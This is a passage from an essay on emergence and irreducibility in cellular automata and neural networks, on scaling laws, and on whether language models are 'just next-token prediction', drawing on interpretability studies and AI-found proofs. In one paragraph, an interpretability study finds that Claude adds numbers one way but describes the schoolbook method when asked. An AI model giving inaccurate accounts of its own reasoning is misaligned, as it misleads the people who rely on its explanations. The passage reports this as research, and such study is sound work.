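We can now make firm predictions about an automaton that looks random. For example, a solid run of 99 black cells will be 39 cells long after 30 steps, whatever surrounds it. But in a random row of 1,000 cells, the longest solid run is usually about ten cells, so within about five steps no black blocks are left to predict. The blocks then stay white forever, while the cells inside them keep changing in ways the summary doesn't record.

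Rule 184, a simple model of traffic on one lane, has a more useful summary. A black cell is a car, and it moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty. In their longer account of the project from 2006, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld give each block of two cells one of three colours, depending on whether it holds zero, one or two cars. These colours follow a rule of their own and show roughly where the road is empty, where traffic flows freely and where it is jammed.

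Israeli and Goldenfeld found summaries for 240 of the 256 rules, including members of all four classes. They could try every possible summary with two colours and blocks of up to four cells, including 65,534 for blocks of four. The 16 failures were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images and colour swaps. Rule 154 belongs to class 2, so a rule that looks simple is not always easy to summarise. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that they failed on these rules only because they lacked computing power, and argue that almost every automaton has a summary if the blocks are large enough.

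Rule 110 is among the 240, but its predictable summary is trivial, so it doesn't refute step 2. Rule 110 never produces the pattern 01010, so this pattern can appear only in the starting row. If we call a block of five cells black when it reads 01010 and white otherwise, all the blocks are white from the first step onwards. We can always predict this correctly without learning anything about the program that Rule 110 is running. Other summaries of Rule 110 keep much more detail. With blocks of twelve cells, for instance, Israeli and Goldenfeld could drop 1,131 of the 4,096 possible patterns, but they removed only details with no lasting effect, so what remained was presumably about as hard to predict as before.

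The 240 successes therefore include some very uninformative ones. The result still refutes the general claim that we can predict nothing about a complicated automaton without running it. In *Complexity is Elusive*, a Physical Review Focus news story about the 2004 study, Goldenfeld goes further and concludes that irreducibility is the wrong way to measure complexity. Wolfram called the study a "nice, small paper" and not very surprising, and said the interesting question is when large-scale rules of this kind appear.

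*From “More Is Different” to Algorithmic Emergence* (2026) proves that no procedure can take any system's rule and reliably find the system's best summary. Some summaries are also no simpler than what they summarise. For example, a universal automaton can imitate a Turing machine, and each of its states can be summarised by the symbol under the machine's head. If the tape holds a random string and the head just moves along it, the history of the summary is that string, which has no shorter description. Researchers can still find good summaries of particular systems, but they have to search for and test them, as Israeli and Goldenfeld did.

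### What irreducibility rules out

Wolfram never defined irreducibility precisely. Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, examines several possible definitions and finds that each rules out only prediction that is perfect in some way, such as covering every case, reaching unlimited time or having no error.

One candidate compares how fast the work grows as the problem gets larger. Suppose that a colony starts from one bacterium, that every bacterium divides in two in each generation, and that none die. We can work out the population after $n$ generations in three ways:

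- Method A goes through the bacteria one at a time in each generation and adds one for each. This takes $1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{n-1} = 2^n - 1$ additions.
- Method B doubles the total once per generation, which takes $n$ steps.
- Method C calculates $2^n$ directly by repeated squaring, and the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of $n$.

| Generations | Steps with A | Steps with B | Steps with C |
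|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,023 | 10 | 4 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 20 | 5 |

Method B predicts the result of Method A with far less work, even though A looks like a process that we have to run to the end. Method C is faster still and reaches generation 20 without calculating generation 19.

Suppose that nobody could ever find a method like C. On one reading of Wolfram, growth of this kind would be irreducible, because no formula would give the answer directly. Yet B would still predict the result of A in 20 steps instead of a million. Under a stricter definition, by Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye, a method is irreducible only if no other method's work grows more slowly. But a method whose work grows more slowly is only certain to be faster in the long run. Tabatabaei Ghomi describes a wasteful version of B whose work also grows in proportion to $n$, but which does so much work in each generation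 that A is faster until about the tenth. So over a limited time, we may be able to predict even a process that meets the stricter definition.

The reading closest to Wolfram's own argument relies on the undecidability of the halting problem, which means that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. There can still be many methods that each give the right answer for a large group of programs.

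On another reading, irreducible processes are problems with no known efficient exact method, such as finding the shortest route through a set of towns. Tabatabaei Ghomi repeats an estimate that 100 towns would take 10⁶² centuries even if every atom in the universe worked on the problem. But the estimate applies only to checking every route, and better algorithms solve problems of this size exactly on an ordinary computer. This supports the main argument that people handle such problems all the time, often with approximate answers that are good enough.

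Tabatabaei Ghomi overstates one point in claiming that irreducibility always disappears once we blur the details. The evidence is Israeli and Goldenfeld's summary of Rule 110, which is trivial. Some coarse questions about Rule 110, such as whether a given pattern will ever appear, are as hard as any.

These limits also matter for the definition of emergence, since Bedau's definition depends on irreducibility. *Emergence Made Ontological?* (Huneman, 2008) defends such definitions using a theorem about a group of simple machines that all receive the same signal, 0 or 1, at each step. A global rule sets the signal by counting how many machines are in each state. If the rule treats all the states alike, for example by sending 0 when they are equally common and 1 otherwise, we can calculate the distant future quickly. If it singles out particular states, prediction becomes one of the hardest problems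 that a computer with a reasonable amount of memory can solve, and there is probably no general method much better than simulation. Huneman argues that this difference is a mathematical fact, so definitions based on irreducibility do not depend on how clever we are.

Huneman also treats emergence as a property of processes, not of the patterns they produce. A checkerboard that flips its colours at every step is easy to predict if the rule is to flip each cell. The same pattern can be the final result of a long simulation of people imitating their neighbours, and then it may count as emergent because nobody could have predicted it without running the simulation.

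Tabatabaei Ghomi replies to Bedau and Huneman with a dilemma. If emergence means that we cannot predict something perfectly, then everything in nature is emergent, because we cannot forecast any real system perfectly. If it means that we cannot predict something well enough for our purposes, then irreducibility does not show that a system is emergent. Huneman's theorem does not solve this second problem, because it concerns exact answers and covers all the machines of a certain kind at once.

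The first half is less convincing for automata. We can predict a lone glider perfectly and forever, so a definition that requires perfect prediction still distinguishes it from the R pentomino. Computer programs, including neural networks, are also exact mathematical objects. Huneman's definition of emergence therefore remains meaningful for such systems, but forecasters can't use it to judge how accurate an approximate prediction could be.

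Perfect prediction sometimes matters in practice too. A developer may want a guarantee that a model will never explain how to make a certain weapon, whatever anyone types. A forecast that is right 99.9% of the time does not establish this, because the guarantee must hold in every case. Wolfram's trade-off is more plausible for guarantees like this than for forecasts of what a new model will generally be able to do.

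### Why a tiny change alters a network but hardly changes its loss

Step 3 of the argument covers both networks and their training, which raise different problems. Running a trained model is cheap, so a developer can test whether it can add by giving it some sums. Forecasting the abilities of a future model requires predicting the result of training, and training is much slower and more expensive than running a model.

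The exact result of training is extremely hard to predict. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a 14-layer network to sort small photographs into ten categories. They then trained it again, changing only one starting weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent (for example, from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313). After one pass through the training photographs, the two networks differed in accuracy by 0.18 percentage points, and after three passes by more than ten. By the end of training, their accuracies were almost the same, at 90.0% and 90.12%.

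To see how much such a change matters, they trained 100 networks, each with a tiny change to one weight, and compared them with 100 networks that started from completely different random weights. They did the same with a small language model.

| | One weight changed slightly | All starting weights different |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs: typical variation in accuracy (percentage points) | 0.21 | 0.23 |
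| Photographs: typical variation in loss | 0.0068 | 0.0074 |
| Photographs: share on which two networks disagree | 10.6% | 10.7% |
| Language: share of predictions on which two models disagree | 17.7% | 17.3% |

Summers and Dinneen found that changing one weight in a network by less than a billionth had about as much effect as replacing all the weights. Tiny rounding variations in the software alone had the same effect. A network with a single layer showed almost no sensitivity of this kind, but adding one hidden layer was enough to produce it. Their networks were small by current standards, and they suggested testing larger ones, including transformers.

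The table also shows that the networks' overall accuracy was stable. Two networks typically gave different answers on about 1,060 of the 10,000 test photographs, but the number of correct answers varied by only about 21 from one network to another. When one network gets a photograph wrong that another gets right, the reverse usually happens on a different photograph, so these differences mostly cancel out in the total.

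The loss is steady because it is an average over many predictions. In the small language model, it was about 4.32 and varied by only about 0.0025 between models that disagreed on more than a sixth of their predictions. *From “More Is Different” to Algorithmic Emergence* gives averaging as one of the main reasons we can describe a gas by its pressure. If the contributions are only weakly related, averaging a hundred times as many makes the result ten times steadier.

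Rule 146 combines sensitivity and stability in a similar way. Israeli and Goldenfeld changed a small part of the starting row without changing the colour of any block. The difference spread through the cells without limit, but the blocks developed exactly as before.

Averaging explains why the loss hardly changes between two training runs of the same size. It does not explain how the loss falls as developers increase scale. Here researchers rely on scaling laws, which are curves that they fit to the results of smaller training runs. A simple version is

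$$L = E + \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

where $L$ is the pretraining loss, $C$ is the amount of computation, and $E$ is the part of the loss that no amount of computation removes. The numbers $E$, $A$ and $\alpha$ come from fitting the curve. Suppose that three training runs, each with ten times the computation of the one before, reach losses of 2.70, 2.50 and 2.34. These fit a curve with $E$ = 1.70, on which the rest of the loss shrinks by a fifth each time, from 1.00 to 0.80 to 0.64. The next run should therefore reach about 2.21. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had forecast the final loss of GPT-4 in this way, from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

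A scaling law is a coarse-grained prediction that relates a model's average error to a few quantities developers control, without tracking individual weights. Unlike the rule for blocks in Rule 146, it is approximate, and researchers found it by measuring training runs rather than by deriving it from gradient descent. It may also stop working if developers change the data or the training method. But it lets developers forecast at least one important property of a large model before they train it, so step 4 does not follow from the unpredictability of individual weights.

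### From loss to capabilities

Most people want to know whether a future model will be able to add three-digit numbers or find flaws in software. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it is a poor guide to performance on any one task.

Suppose that one token in every 100,000 of the text is the answer to a three-digit sum. A model that gives these answers a probability of 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6 on each. If it learns to give them a probability of 0.9, that loss falls to about 0.1. The model now usually succeeds where it almost always failed, but its average loss over the whole text falls by only 4.5 ÷ 100,000, or 0.000045. That is more than 50 times smaller than the variation between runs of Summers and Dinneen's language model, which makes it too small to notice. Two models with the same average loss could also have different strengths, with one better at arithmetic and the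 other at French.

The same limit applies to Rule 146. A white block can contain any of seven patterns, and its middle cell is black in three of them, so someone who can predict every block's colour still can't tell whether the middle cell of a white block will be black. Wolfram has a similar doubt about the smooth curves that appear when researchers train large networks. He compares them to an EEG, a recording of the combined electrical activity of many brain cells, and says it is unclear whether we can learn anything from them about how the network processes information.

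A capability may still be predictable. Forecasters can measure it in smaller models and check whether it improves along a regular curve or depends on the loss in a regular way. They have to do this separately for each capability, and it will be harder for capabilities that vary with the random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights.

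## What the analogy proves about "just next-token prediction"

Developers can at least test existing models. But some critics hold that no test score could show that a language model knows or understands anything, and their arguments are better than the phrase "just next-token prediction" makes them sound.

### The dismissal at its strongest

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), the source of the phrase "stochastic parrot", starts from the idea that language pairs form with meaning. Form is the marks on a page or the sounds in the air. Meaning is a relationship between those forms and something outside language, according to a definition that Bender (2024) repeats from earlier work with Alexander Koller. A model's training text contains only forms, so the model can learn which words go together without learning what any of them refers to.

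Bender and Koller illustrated this in 2020 with a story about two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns so well that it can cut the cable and reply in place of one of them. It handles small talk smoothly. But when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking, mentions some sticks and asks what to do, the octopus has no useful reply because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

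Bender, Gebru and colleagues also explain why people might not notice the problem. Readers of any fluent text automatically imagine a writer who has beliefs and wants to convey something, so they supply part of the coherence they find.

*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion about belief and knowledge. If we type "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and the model continues "Neil Armstrong", Shanahan says that we have really asked which words are likely to come next, given the text that people have written. Knowing that "Burundi" tends to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Knowing that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" in the nursery rhyme is knowledge only of which word comes next, because "twinkle, twinkle, little" doesn't state a fact.

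Shanahan also anticipated the reply that a network learning to predict text might discover emergent internal mechanisms that deserve names such as "knowledge" and "belief". He answers that these mechanisms, whatever they are, "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth" of the words, because the model has nothing outside the text to check them against. An encyclopedia likewise contains knowledge about Burundi without believing any of it.

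That answer seems too strong. A mechanism can track the truth about a subject without being able to check its answers. If a network adds 457 and 268 by a method that works for nearly every pair of numbers, its output depends on what the true sum is. But Shanahan is right that such a network, working alone, has no independent way to discover a mistake.

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) denies having meant that chatbots are "just" next-token predictors. The original 2022 paper was about when the word "belief" is appropriate. Shanahan thinks the word fits most naturally in situations like one where someone looks inside a pot, finds it empty and changes what they say. A chatbot that only exchanges text can't do this. As developers add vision, web access, the ability to run code and perhaps a robot body, the word needs fewer caveats.

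People use "stochastic parrot" for several of these claims at once. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* argues that a critic who loses the argument on one version can switch to another without acknowledging it. One version is Bender's view, reported in WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us*, that these systems don't reason or create, and only put information together by probability. This is partly a claim about what the systems can do, so tests can provide direct evidence about it. The argument from form and meaning is about what understanding requires, and no test can settle it without a definition of understanding.

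### The reply from emergence

In *Wet Bags of Atoms Teaching Sand to Think*, Turner tells readers that they, too, are "just" carbon, oxygen, hydrogen and a few other elements obeying the laws of physics. Turner calls this description accurate but useless because it leaves out memories, decisions and everything else that makes a person interesting. Turner concludes that "just next-token prediction" has the same flaw, and that the higher-level patterns in language models deserve their own vocabulary.

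Scott Alexander separates the levels more carefully in Astral Codex Ten. Evolution produced brains that learn, and according to the theory of predictive coding, they learn largely by predicting the next sensation. A child learns to add partly because addition predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". In this comparison, AI companies correspond to evolution, and next-token prediction corresponds to sensory prediction. People and models are therefore both predictors during training, but neither needs to be thinking about prediction while doing a sum. The products of such a process can even act against its goal, as when a monk, whose brain evolution shaped for reproduction, chooses celibacy.

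Predictive coding is an influential theory but not an established one, and Alexander admits that the parallel with AI is inexact. The rebuttal needs only one case of a narrow goal producing broad abilities, and evolution is one whether or not brains learn by prediction. But neither essay's comparison can show that training a particular language model had the same result. Alexander writes that the inside of an AI "probably" looks like a model of the world, and that claim needs evidence other than the comparison.

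### A test with likelihoods

Probability theory shows how far the analogy can take us. Let $A$ be the claim that a system can reason, and $S$ the fact that it works by simple steps. Bayes' rule tells us how learning $S$ should change the odds of $A$:

$$\frac{P(A \mid S)}{P(\text{not }A \mid S)} = \frac{P(S \mid A)}{P(S \mid \text{not }A)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not }A)}$$

The last fraction is the odds before we learned $S$. The fraction before it, the likelihood ratio, is the probability that a system works by simple steps if it can reason, divided by the same probability if it can't.

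A critic who says "it only follows a simple rule, so it can't reason" is assuming that $P(S \mid A)$ is zero or close to it. The brain is a good reason to reject that assumption, since people reason and their neurons only pass signals to one another. But every computer program also works by simple steps, including programs that do nothing useful, so $S$ is about as likely whether or not the system can reason, and the likelihood ratio is about 1. Someone who thought at the start that a model had a 30% chance of being able to reason should still think so after considering both the critic's argument and the analogy in Turner.

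The weather easily passes Turner's test. Air pushes on neighbouring air according to a few equations, and this produces hurricanes, which meteorologists describe with a separate vocabulary. But that doesn't imply that a hurricane can do arithmetic. An elementary cellular automaton with a randomly chosen rule also works by simple steps, and it will probably settle into a fixed or repeating pattern.

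Suppose someone replaces all the weights in the network behind a chatbot with random numbers. The result is an untrained network with the same units, the same formula and the same number of weights, and it still produces one token at a time. If a critic called it "just weighted sums", Turner's reply about atoms would apply word for word. Yet a typical untrained network with a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens gives each token roughly the same probability, so its loss is about ln 250,000, or 12.4, and it writes gibberish. Turner's reply applies equally well to this network and to Claude, so it can't show that Claude can reason.

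Useful evidence has a likelihood ratio far from 1. Suppose that systems that can reason pass a certain exam 80% of the time and other systems pass it 1% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that a system can reason by 80, which raises a 30% chance to about 97%. If the answers were in the training text, systems that only memorise would also pass, and the ratio would fall towards 1.

### Programs that learned to copy themselves

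The most ambitious attempt to draw a positive conclusion from simple beginnings comes from Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google. In *Computational Life* (2024), he and his colleagues filled a simulated "soup" with 131,072 short programs, each made of 64 random bytes. The programming language had only ten instructions, for moving along a tape, changing or copying a byte, and looping. Most bytes were not instructions, and the computer skipped them.

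In each round, the software joined pairs of programs end to end, ran each pair as a single program, and cut it in two again. Instructions and data shared the same tape, so a program could overwrite itself or its partner. The researchers set no goals or rewards.

For a long time, little seemed to happen. Then, in about 40% of the runs, a program that copied itself onto its partner appeared within 16,000 rounds. The copies made further copies and soon took over the soup. More complicated programs followed as the replicators competed for space. Random mutations were not necessary, because the programs produced enough variety by rewriting one another.

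This is a better example than a glider for someone who thinks that function always needs a designer, because copying is a job that a program can do well or badly, and nobody had given the programs that job. The researchers also tried another very simple language, in which people can write self-replicating programs by hand, but none arose spontaneously in their experiments. Both languages are universal, so simple rules and the power to compute anything don't guarantee that a soup will produce replicators, and the researchers had to run both soups to find out which one would.

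Agüera y Arcas draws much larger conclusions in the 2025 book *What Is Intelligence?* He argues that life was computational from the start, because anything that reproduces has to contain instructions for building itself and also carry them out. Replicators become more complex by merging into larger wholes, as the ancestors of our cells did when they took in bacteria. A living thing lasts longer if it can predict its surroundings and itself, and he treats intelligence as essentially this ability. Language models predict well enough to handle an enormous range of tasks, so he counts them as really intelligent.

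The soup supports the first part of this argument, that functions can arise without a designer. It doesn't support the claim that intelligence is prediction, which the conclusion about language models depends on. Shanahan, for one, could accept everything about the soup and still ask whether a system that predicts sentences believes any of them.

The soup also differs from training in what it favours. A replicator spreads through the soup because it copies itself, but adding numbers would give a program no comparable advantage. Next-token training rewards correct addition, which gives us some reason to expect a network to learn it, but we still have to check whether it did.

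### What researchers found inside

One way to check is to look for structure in the network that a parrot would not need. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues did this with the small transformer that learned Othello, a game in which players take turns placing discs on a grid of 64 squares and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line. They trained the model on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares such as "E3, D3", with no board or rules included. After training, 0.01% of its top predictions were illegal moves, compared with 93% before.

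Memorization could not explain this. The researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves, trained another copy without any games that began with it, and then tested the copy on those games. Its error rate was only 0.02%.

Next they trained a second, small network, called a probe, to predict from the transformer's internal numbers whether each square of the board was empty, black or white. The best probe was wrong about 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe on an untrained transformer was wrong about 26% of them, so the information came from the transformer's training and not from the probe itself.

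A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers tested whether changing the internal board would change the model's predictions. They altered the numbers inside the transformer until the probe's reading showed one disc in a different colour, then checked which moves the model treated as legal. Its predictions differed from the legal moves on the altered board by an average of 2.68 squares before the change and 0.12 after it. The method worked even for boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce, which could not have appeared in training. If the model had relied only on which moves usually follow which, there would be no reason for its predictions to fit those boards.

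In 2024 another group, including Adam Karvonen and Can Rager, studied how the model works out the state of the board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* reports that it uses many separate rules of thumb, each covering a few particular squares. One rule might be that if a disc has just landed on a certain edge square and the next two squares are occupied, the discs on those two squares have probably been flipped. Someone who understands Othello can apply a single rule for flipping discs anywhere, even on a larger board, but rules tied to particular squares don't transfer in this way.

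These findings are compatible. The model tracks the board and uses that information, but it works out the board's state with a collection of shortcuts. This refutes the claim that next-token training can teach only which symbols follow which. It is not evidence that the model understands the game as a person does, and Othello is much smaller and more orderly than the world that ordinary text describes.

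In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers studied the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller chatbot models at the time. They built a substitute for parts of the model that used millions of more readable units called features, one of which might be active for the word "rabbit". They then traced how features influenced one another on the way to an answer, and tested the result by turning features up or down in the original model.

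In one test, researchers asked Claude for a second line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line, before Claude began the second. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, the new line led up to "green". Claude was still producing one token at a time, but it had picked the rhyme word in advance and chosen the words before it to lead there.

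They also traced how Claude adds 36 and 59. One path through the network roughly estimated the size of the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. Neither path used the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, but when the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described that method, as people do in the text it had learned from. So a model can answer correctly and still misdescribe how it got the answer.

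The tracing gave the researchers a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the substitute captured only a fraction of the calculation. Krakauer and colleagues, who associate intelligence with compact concepts, quote the researchers on the "massive complexity" behind even simple responses and take it as a reason to doubt that the models have such concepts. Still, many people thought a next-token predictor could not plan a rhyme, and here the researchers could change the line by changing the plan.

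### A proof that nobody had written

A model's performance can also settle the question, if the answer could not have been in its training text and we don't have to judge it by whether it seems to make sense. A mathematical result from October 2026 comes close to meeting both conditions.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has $n$ variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions that each mention three of them, such as "$x$ is true, or $y$ is true, or $z$ is false". The question is whether any assignment of true and false satisfies the whole list. There are $2^n$ assignments, so trying them all takes over a million checks for 20 variables and over a quadrillion for 50. Faster methods existed, but the time they needed still grew exponentially with $n$. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that exponential growth was unavoidable.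 Their hypothesis says that, for some fixed number $c$ above zero, every method needs time of at least $2^{cn}$.

Many researchers relied on the hypothesis to argue that other problems were hard. It is false. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that a method from OpenAI solves the puzzle, for $m$ conditions, in time

$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\; 2^{\,O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

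The $O$ omits constant factors. The important part is the fraction $\log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}$, which takes the place of $c$ and shrinks very slowly towards zero as $n$ grows. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1 when $n$ is 65,536 and falls to one half only when $n$ reaches $2^{256}$, which is close to the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The method is therefore useless in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to trying every assignment unless the puzzle has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and conditions, far more than any computer could store. But the hypothesis was about what happens as $n$ grows without limit, so the refutation still holds.

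Anthropic independently reached a similar result. According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the main algorithm on 16 October with no human input, after writing 14 million tokens. Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation.

The model can't have copied the refutation, because none existed. The result also doesn't depend on the generous reader that Bender, Gebru and colleagues describe. Both companies supplied proofs in Lean, whose checker would reject a fluent but faulty step. People still have to check that the statement in Lean is the one they care about. Szeider did this for OpenAI's proof and found the statement correct, though for a slightly weaker bound. The mathematicians Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler versions within days, and a month later the consultant John D. Cook (2026) reported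 another in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

Whatever produced the 14 million tokens was steering towards an answer, because random guessing would not have produced a proof, even with a checker available. The chance of picking a particular sequence of 1,000 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 250,000 is about one in 10⁵³⁹⁸, and although a proof can be written in many ways, there are nowhere near enough of them to make up for that.

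Another objection is that the models only recombine known mathematics. In May 2026, after OpenAI resolved a problem about distances between points, the computer scientist Bill Gasarch suggested that such successes might be rare because the necessary mathematics was already known. Gasarch (2026) takes this back in *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations* and suspects that 99% of all theorems use known mathematics. On 1 September, Gasarch had also put off writing about AI until it solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics, and OpenAI announced a solution to one a week later.

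One success is also little evidence of reliability. In early October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems, but Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, points out that these were under 10% of the problems the AI had worked on. A failure rate above 90% would be unacceptable in routine work such as accounting. But solving problems that had defeated specialists for years is still overwhelming evidence against the claim that these systems can't reason or create, at least in the ordinary sense in which a mathematician reasons towards a proof.

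The proofs show that a system that writes one token at a time can do research mathematics. They are weaker evidence about next-token *training*, because developers now also use reinforcement learning, and predicting text alone might not have been enough to teach the system that.

### From capability to understanding

Hexagon, the online archive hosting Anthropic's paper, labels it as mainly AI-generated and records that people understand "some parts" of it. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* similarly describes its new manuscripts as a form of raw research data, and the company asked outside experts to organise groups that would make sense of them. It would be odd if people trying to follow a proof could come to understand it while the system that produced it understood nothing, but that judgment depends on what understanding is, which we can't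 learn from the proof.

On one view, understanding something means being able to do the right things with it, such as explaining it, applying it to new cases and noticing errors. Anyone who accepts this can judge a model's understanding of each subject by its abilities in that subject. On this view, a model that can prove theorems about 3-SAT and answer follow-up questions understands 3-SAT to that extent. The adding example shows why the follow-up questions matter, since Claude could do the sum but could not correctly explain how it had done it.

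Bender's definition requires a link between words and something outside language. The premise that current systems have such a link is easier to defend now than it was in 2021. Developers now train models with reinforcement learning, rewarding them according to what happens when the code they write runs. The blogger segyges argues in *polly wants a better argument* that such signals meet Bender and Koller's standard for "partial grounding", at least for a programming language such as Java. The 2021 paper defined language models as systems trained to predict strings, so segyges thinks its defenders must either limit the argument to an outdated kind of system or accept that newer ones have some access to meaning.

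Shanahan's example of the pot is a useful check on this. Kelsey Piper describes in The Argument how a video game crashed while Claude was modifying it. Piper told Claude that a screenshot of the error was on the desktop. Claude found the file, read the message, worked out the cause and changed the code, and the game then ran. This is a small version of going over to the pot and looking inside. The word "belief" still needs caveats, since Claude's world here consisted of files, but Shanahan said this kind of behaviour would make the word fit better.

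Other philosophers set a requirement that better performance alone would not meet. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that words mean something only if the speaker has suitable beliefs about what they mean, and that next-token training gives us no reason to think models have such beliefs. Someone who disagrees has to show that internal structure of the kind Anthropic traced can amount to such a belief, or that meaning doesn't require one. A feature for "rabbit" that can steer a whole line of verse is at least a candidate for such a belief.

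### From capability to experience

To infer from a model's abilities that it feels anything, we need the further premise that the right organisation is enough for experience, whatever the system is made of. Many philosophers accept a version of this premise, but they disagree about which organisation is the right one. Someone who thinks experience depends on living cells can accept every proof and tracing experiment and still deny that Claude experiences anything. Chalmers's view that consciousness is strongly emergent doesn't settle the question either, because we would still need to know which physical systems the extra laws of nature apply to.

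Asking a model whether it feels anything is not much help. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) agrees that current models are more than stochastic parrots, and reports that many of them will discuss their own supposed consciousness. But models learn from thousands of years of human writing about inner life, so a model that felt nothing would quite likely produce the same sentences as one that did. Developers can also train a model to claim experience or to deny it. A model's statements about its experience therefore have a likelihood ratio close to 1, as does the fact that it works by simple steps.

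## How far trained networks resemble systems with fixed rules

A single system in which simple steps produce something impressive is enough to rebut the dismissal of language models as "just next-token prediction". But if we explain a model's abilities as coming from the interaction of the network's units, as patterns in the Game of Life come from the interaction of squares, the explanation depends on how alike the two systems are.

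### When an analogy supports a conclusion

Similarities are easy to find, but they are often poor evidence of further similarities. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have life because, like Earth, they orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in some cases have moons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes an even weaker case. The relation "has the same colour as" between swans follows the same logical laws as "has the same length as" between lines. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that gives us no reason to expect lines of the same length to do so.

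In 1966, the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed two conditions that rule out such arguments. First, in the system we understand better, the shared features must be causally connected to the feature we want to carry over. Second, the other system must not lack anything essential to that connection. For example, physicists once treated heat as a fluid. By Hesse's standard, the analogy failed when they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

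Both conditions are slightly too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning resembled laboratory electricity and guessed that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too, though he knew of no causal link between these similarities and the attraction to points. Paul Bartha's 2010 version of the tests therefore also accepts clear connections that are not causal, such as a mathematical proof, and counts only the differences that would break the connection being relied on.

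In the Game of Life, the patterns come from applying one rule again and again to squares that affect one another. A language model differs from this in several ways, some of which matter more than others:

| | Game of Life | Language model | Does the difference break the connection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | The same for every square | The same formula for every unit, with different weights | Yes, if the weights do most of the work |
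| Parts | Each square responds to eight neighbours | The calculation at each token can use all the text before it | No, since wider connections make complicated behaviour easier |
| Starting state | A few live squares can be enough | A short question can be enough | No |
| Source of structure | The rule and the starting squares | Mostly the training data | Yes |
| Selection for a goal | None | Training favours better predictions, and later better answers | Yes, when the conclusion is about useful abilities |

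The weights matter, since an untrained network with the same units writes gibberish. The interaction of many simple units therefore isn't enough to produce arithmetic or grammar. The analogy supports the conclusion that units can do together what none of them can do alone, but not the stronger claim that a network's abilities arise in the same way as gliders in the Game of Life.

### Counting the information

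The rules differ enormously in size. An elementary automaton has eight entries in its table, each black or white, so its rule takes 8 bits. In the Game of Life, a square's next state depends on whether it is live and on how many of its neighbours are live, from none to eight. That makes 2 × 9 = 18 cases, so the rule takes 18 bits. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion weights. At eight bits each, they take 8 trillion bits, more than 400 billion times as many as the rule of the Game of Life.

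A model has learned less than its storage size suggests. Developers can often round the weights to four bits each with little harm to performance. An untrained network of the same size also fills 8 trillion bits, although a short program can regenerate all its random weights from a single number. But no known short program could regenerate the trained weights without the training text. Kimi K2's training text was about 15 trillion tokens, derived mostly from human writing.

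Automata are surprising because they produce rich behaviour from so little. The Game of Life's 18-bit rule and five live squares determine all 1,103 steps of the R pentomino. A language model's behaviour depends on a large body of training text as well as its rules. It can still surprise us, but because of how much next-token prediction can extract from that text.

Rule 110 resembles a language model more closely than the R pentomino does, because Cook's construction puts the whole program in the starting row. A trained network likewise combines a fixed formula with a huge, very specific set of numbers, its weights. In both cases, we can infer almost nothing about what the whole can do from the simplicity of the fixed part. The main difference is that Cook designed the row by working out how gliders collide, whereas gradient descent finds the weights by repeated correction.

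### Hopfield's memory network

A much smaller network also combines a collective effect with stored information, but in this case the two can be separated. In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, Hopfield (1982) wanted a memory that could recover a whole item from part of it, as a physicist might recall a journal reference from one author's name and the year.

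In the usual version, each unit is either +1 or −1, and every unit connects to every other. To store $n$ patterns, we set the weight between units $i$ and $j$ to

$$T_{ij} = \sum_{s=1}^{n} x_i^s\, x_j^s, \qquad T_{ii} = 0$$

where $x_i^s$ is the value of unit $i$ in pattern $s$. Each pattern adds 1 to the weight if the two units agree in it and subtracts 1 if they differ. To recall a pattern, the units update one at a time in random order. Each multiplies the values of the other units by the weights, adds up the results and takes the sign of the total:

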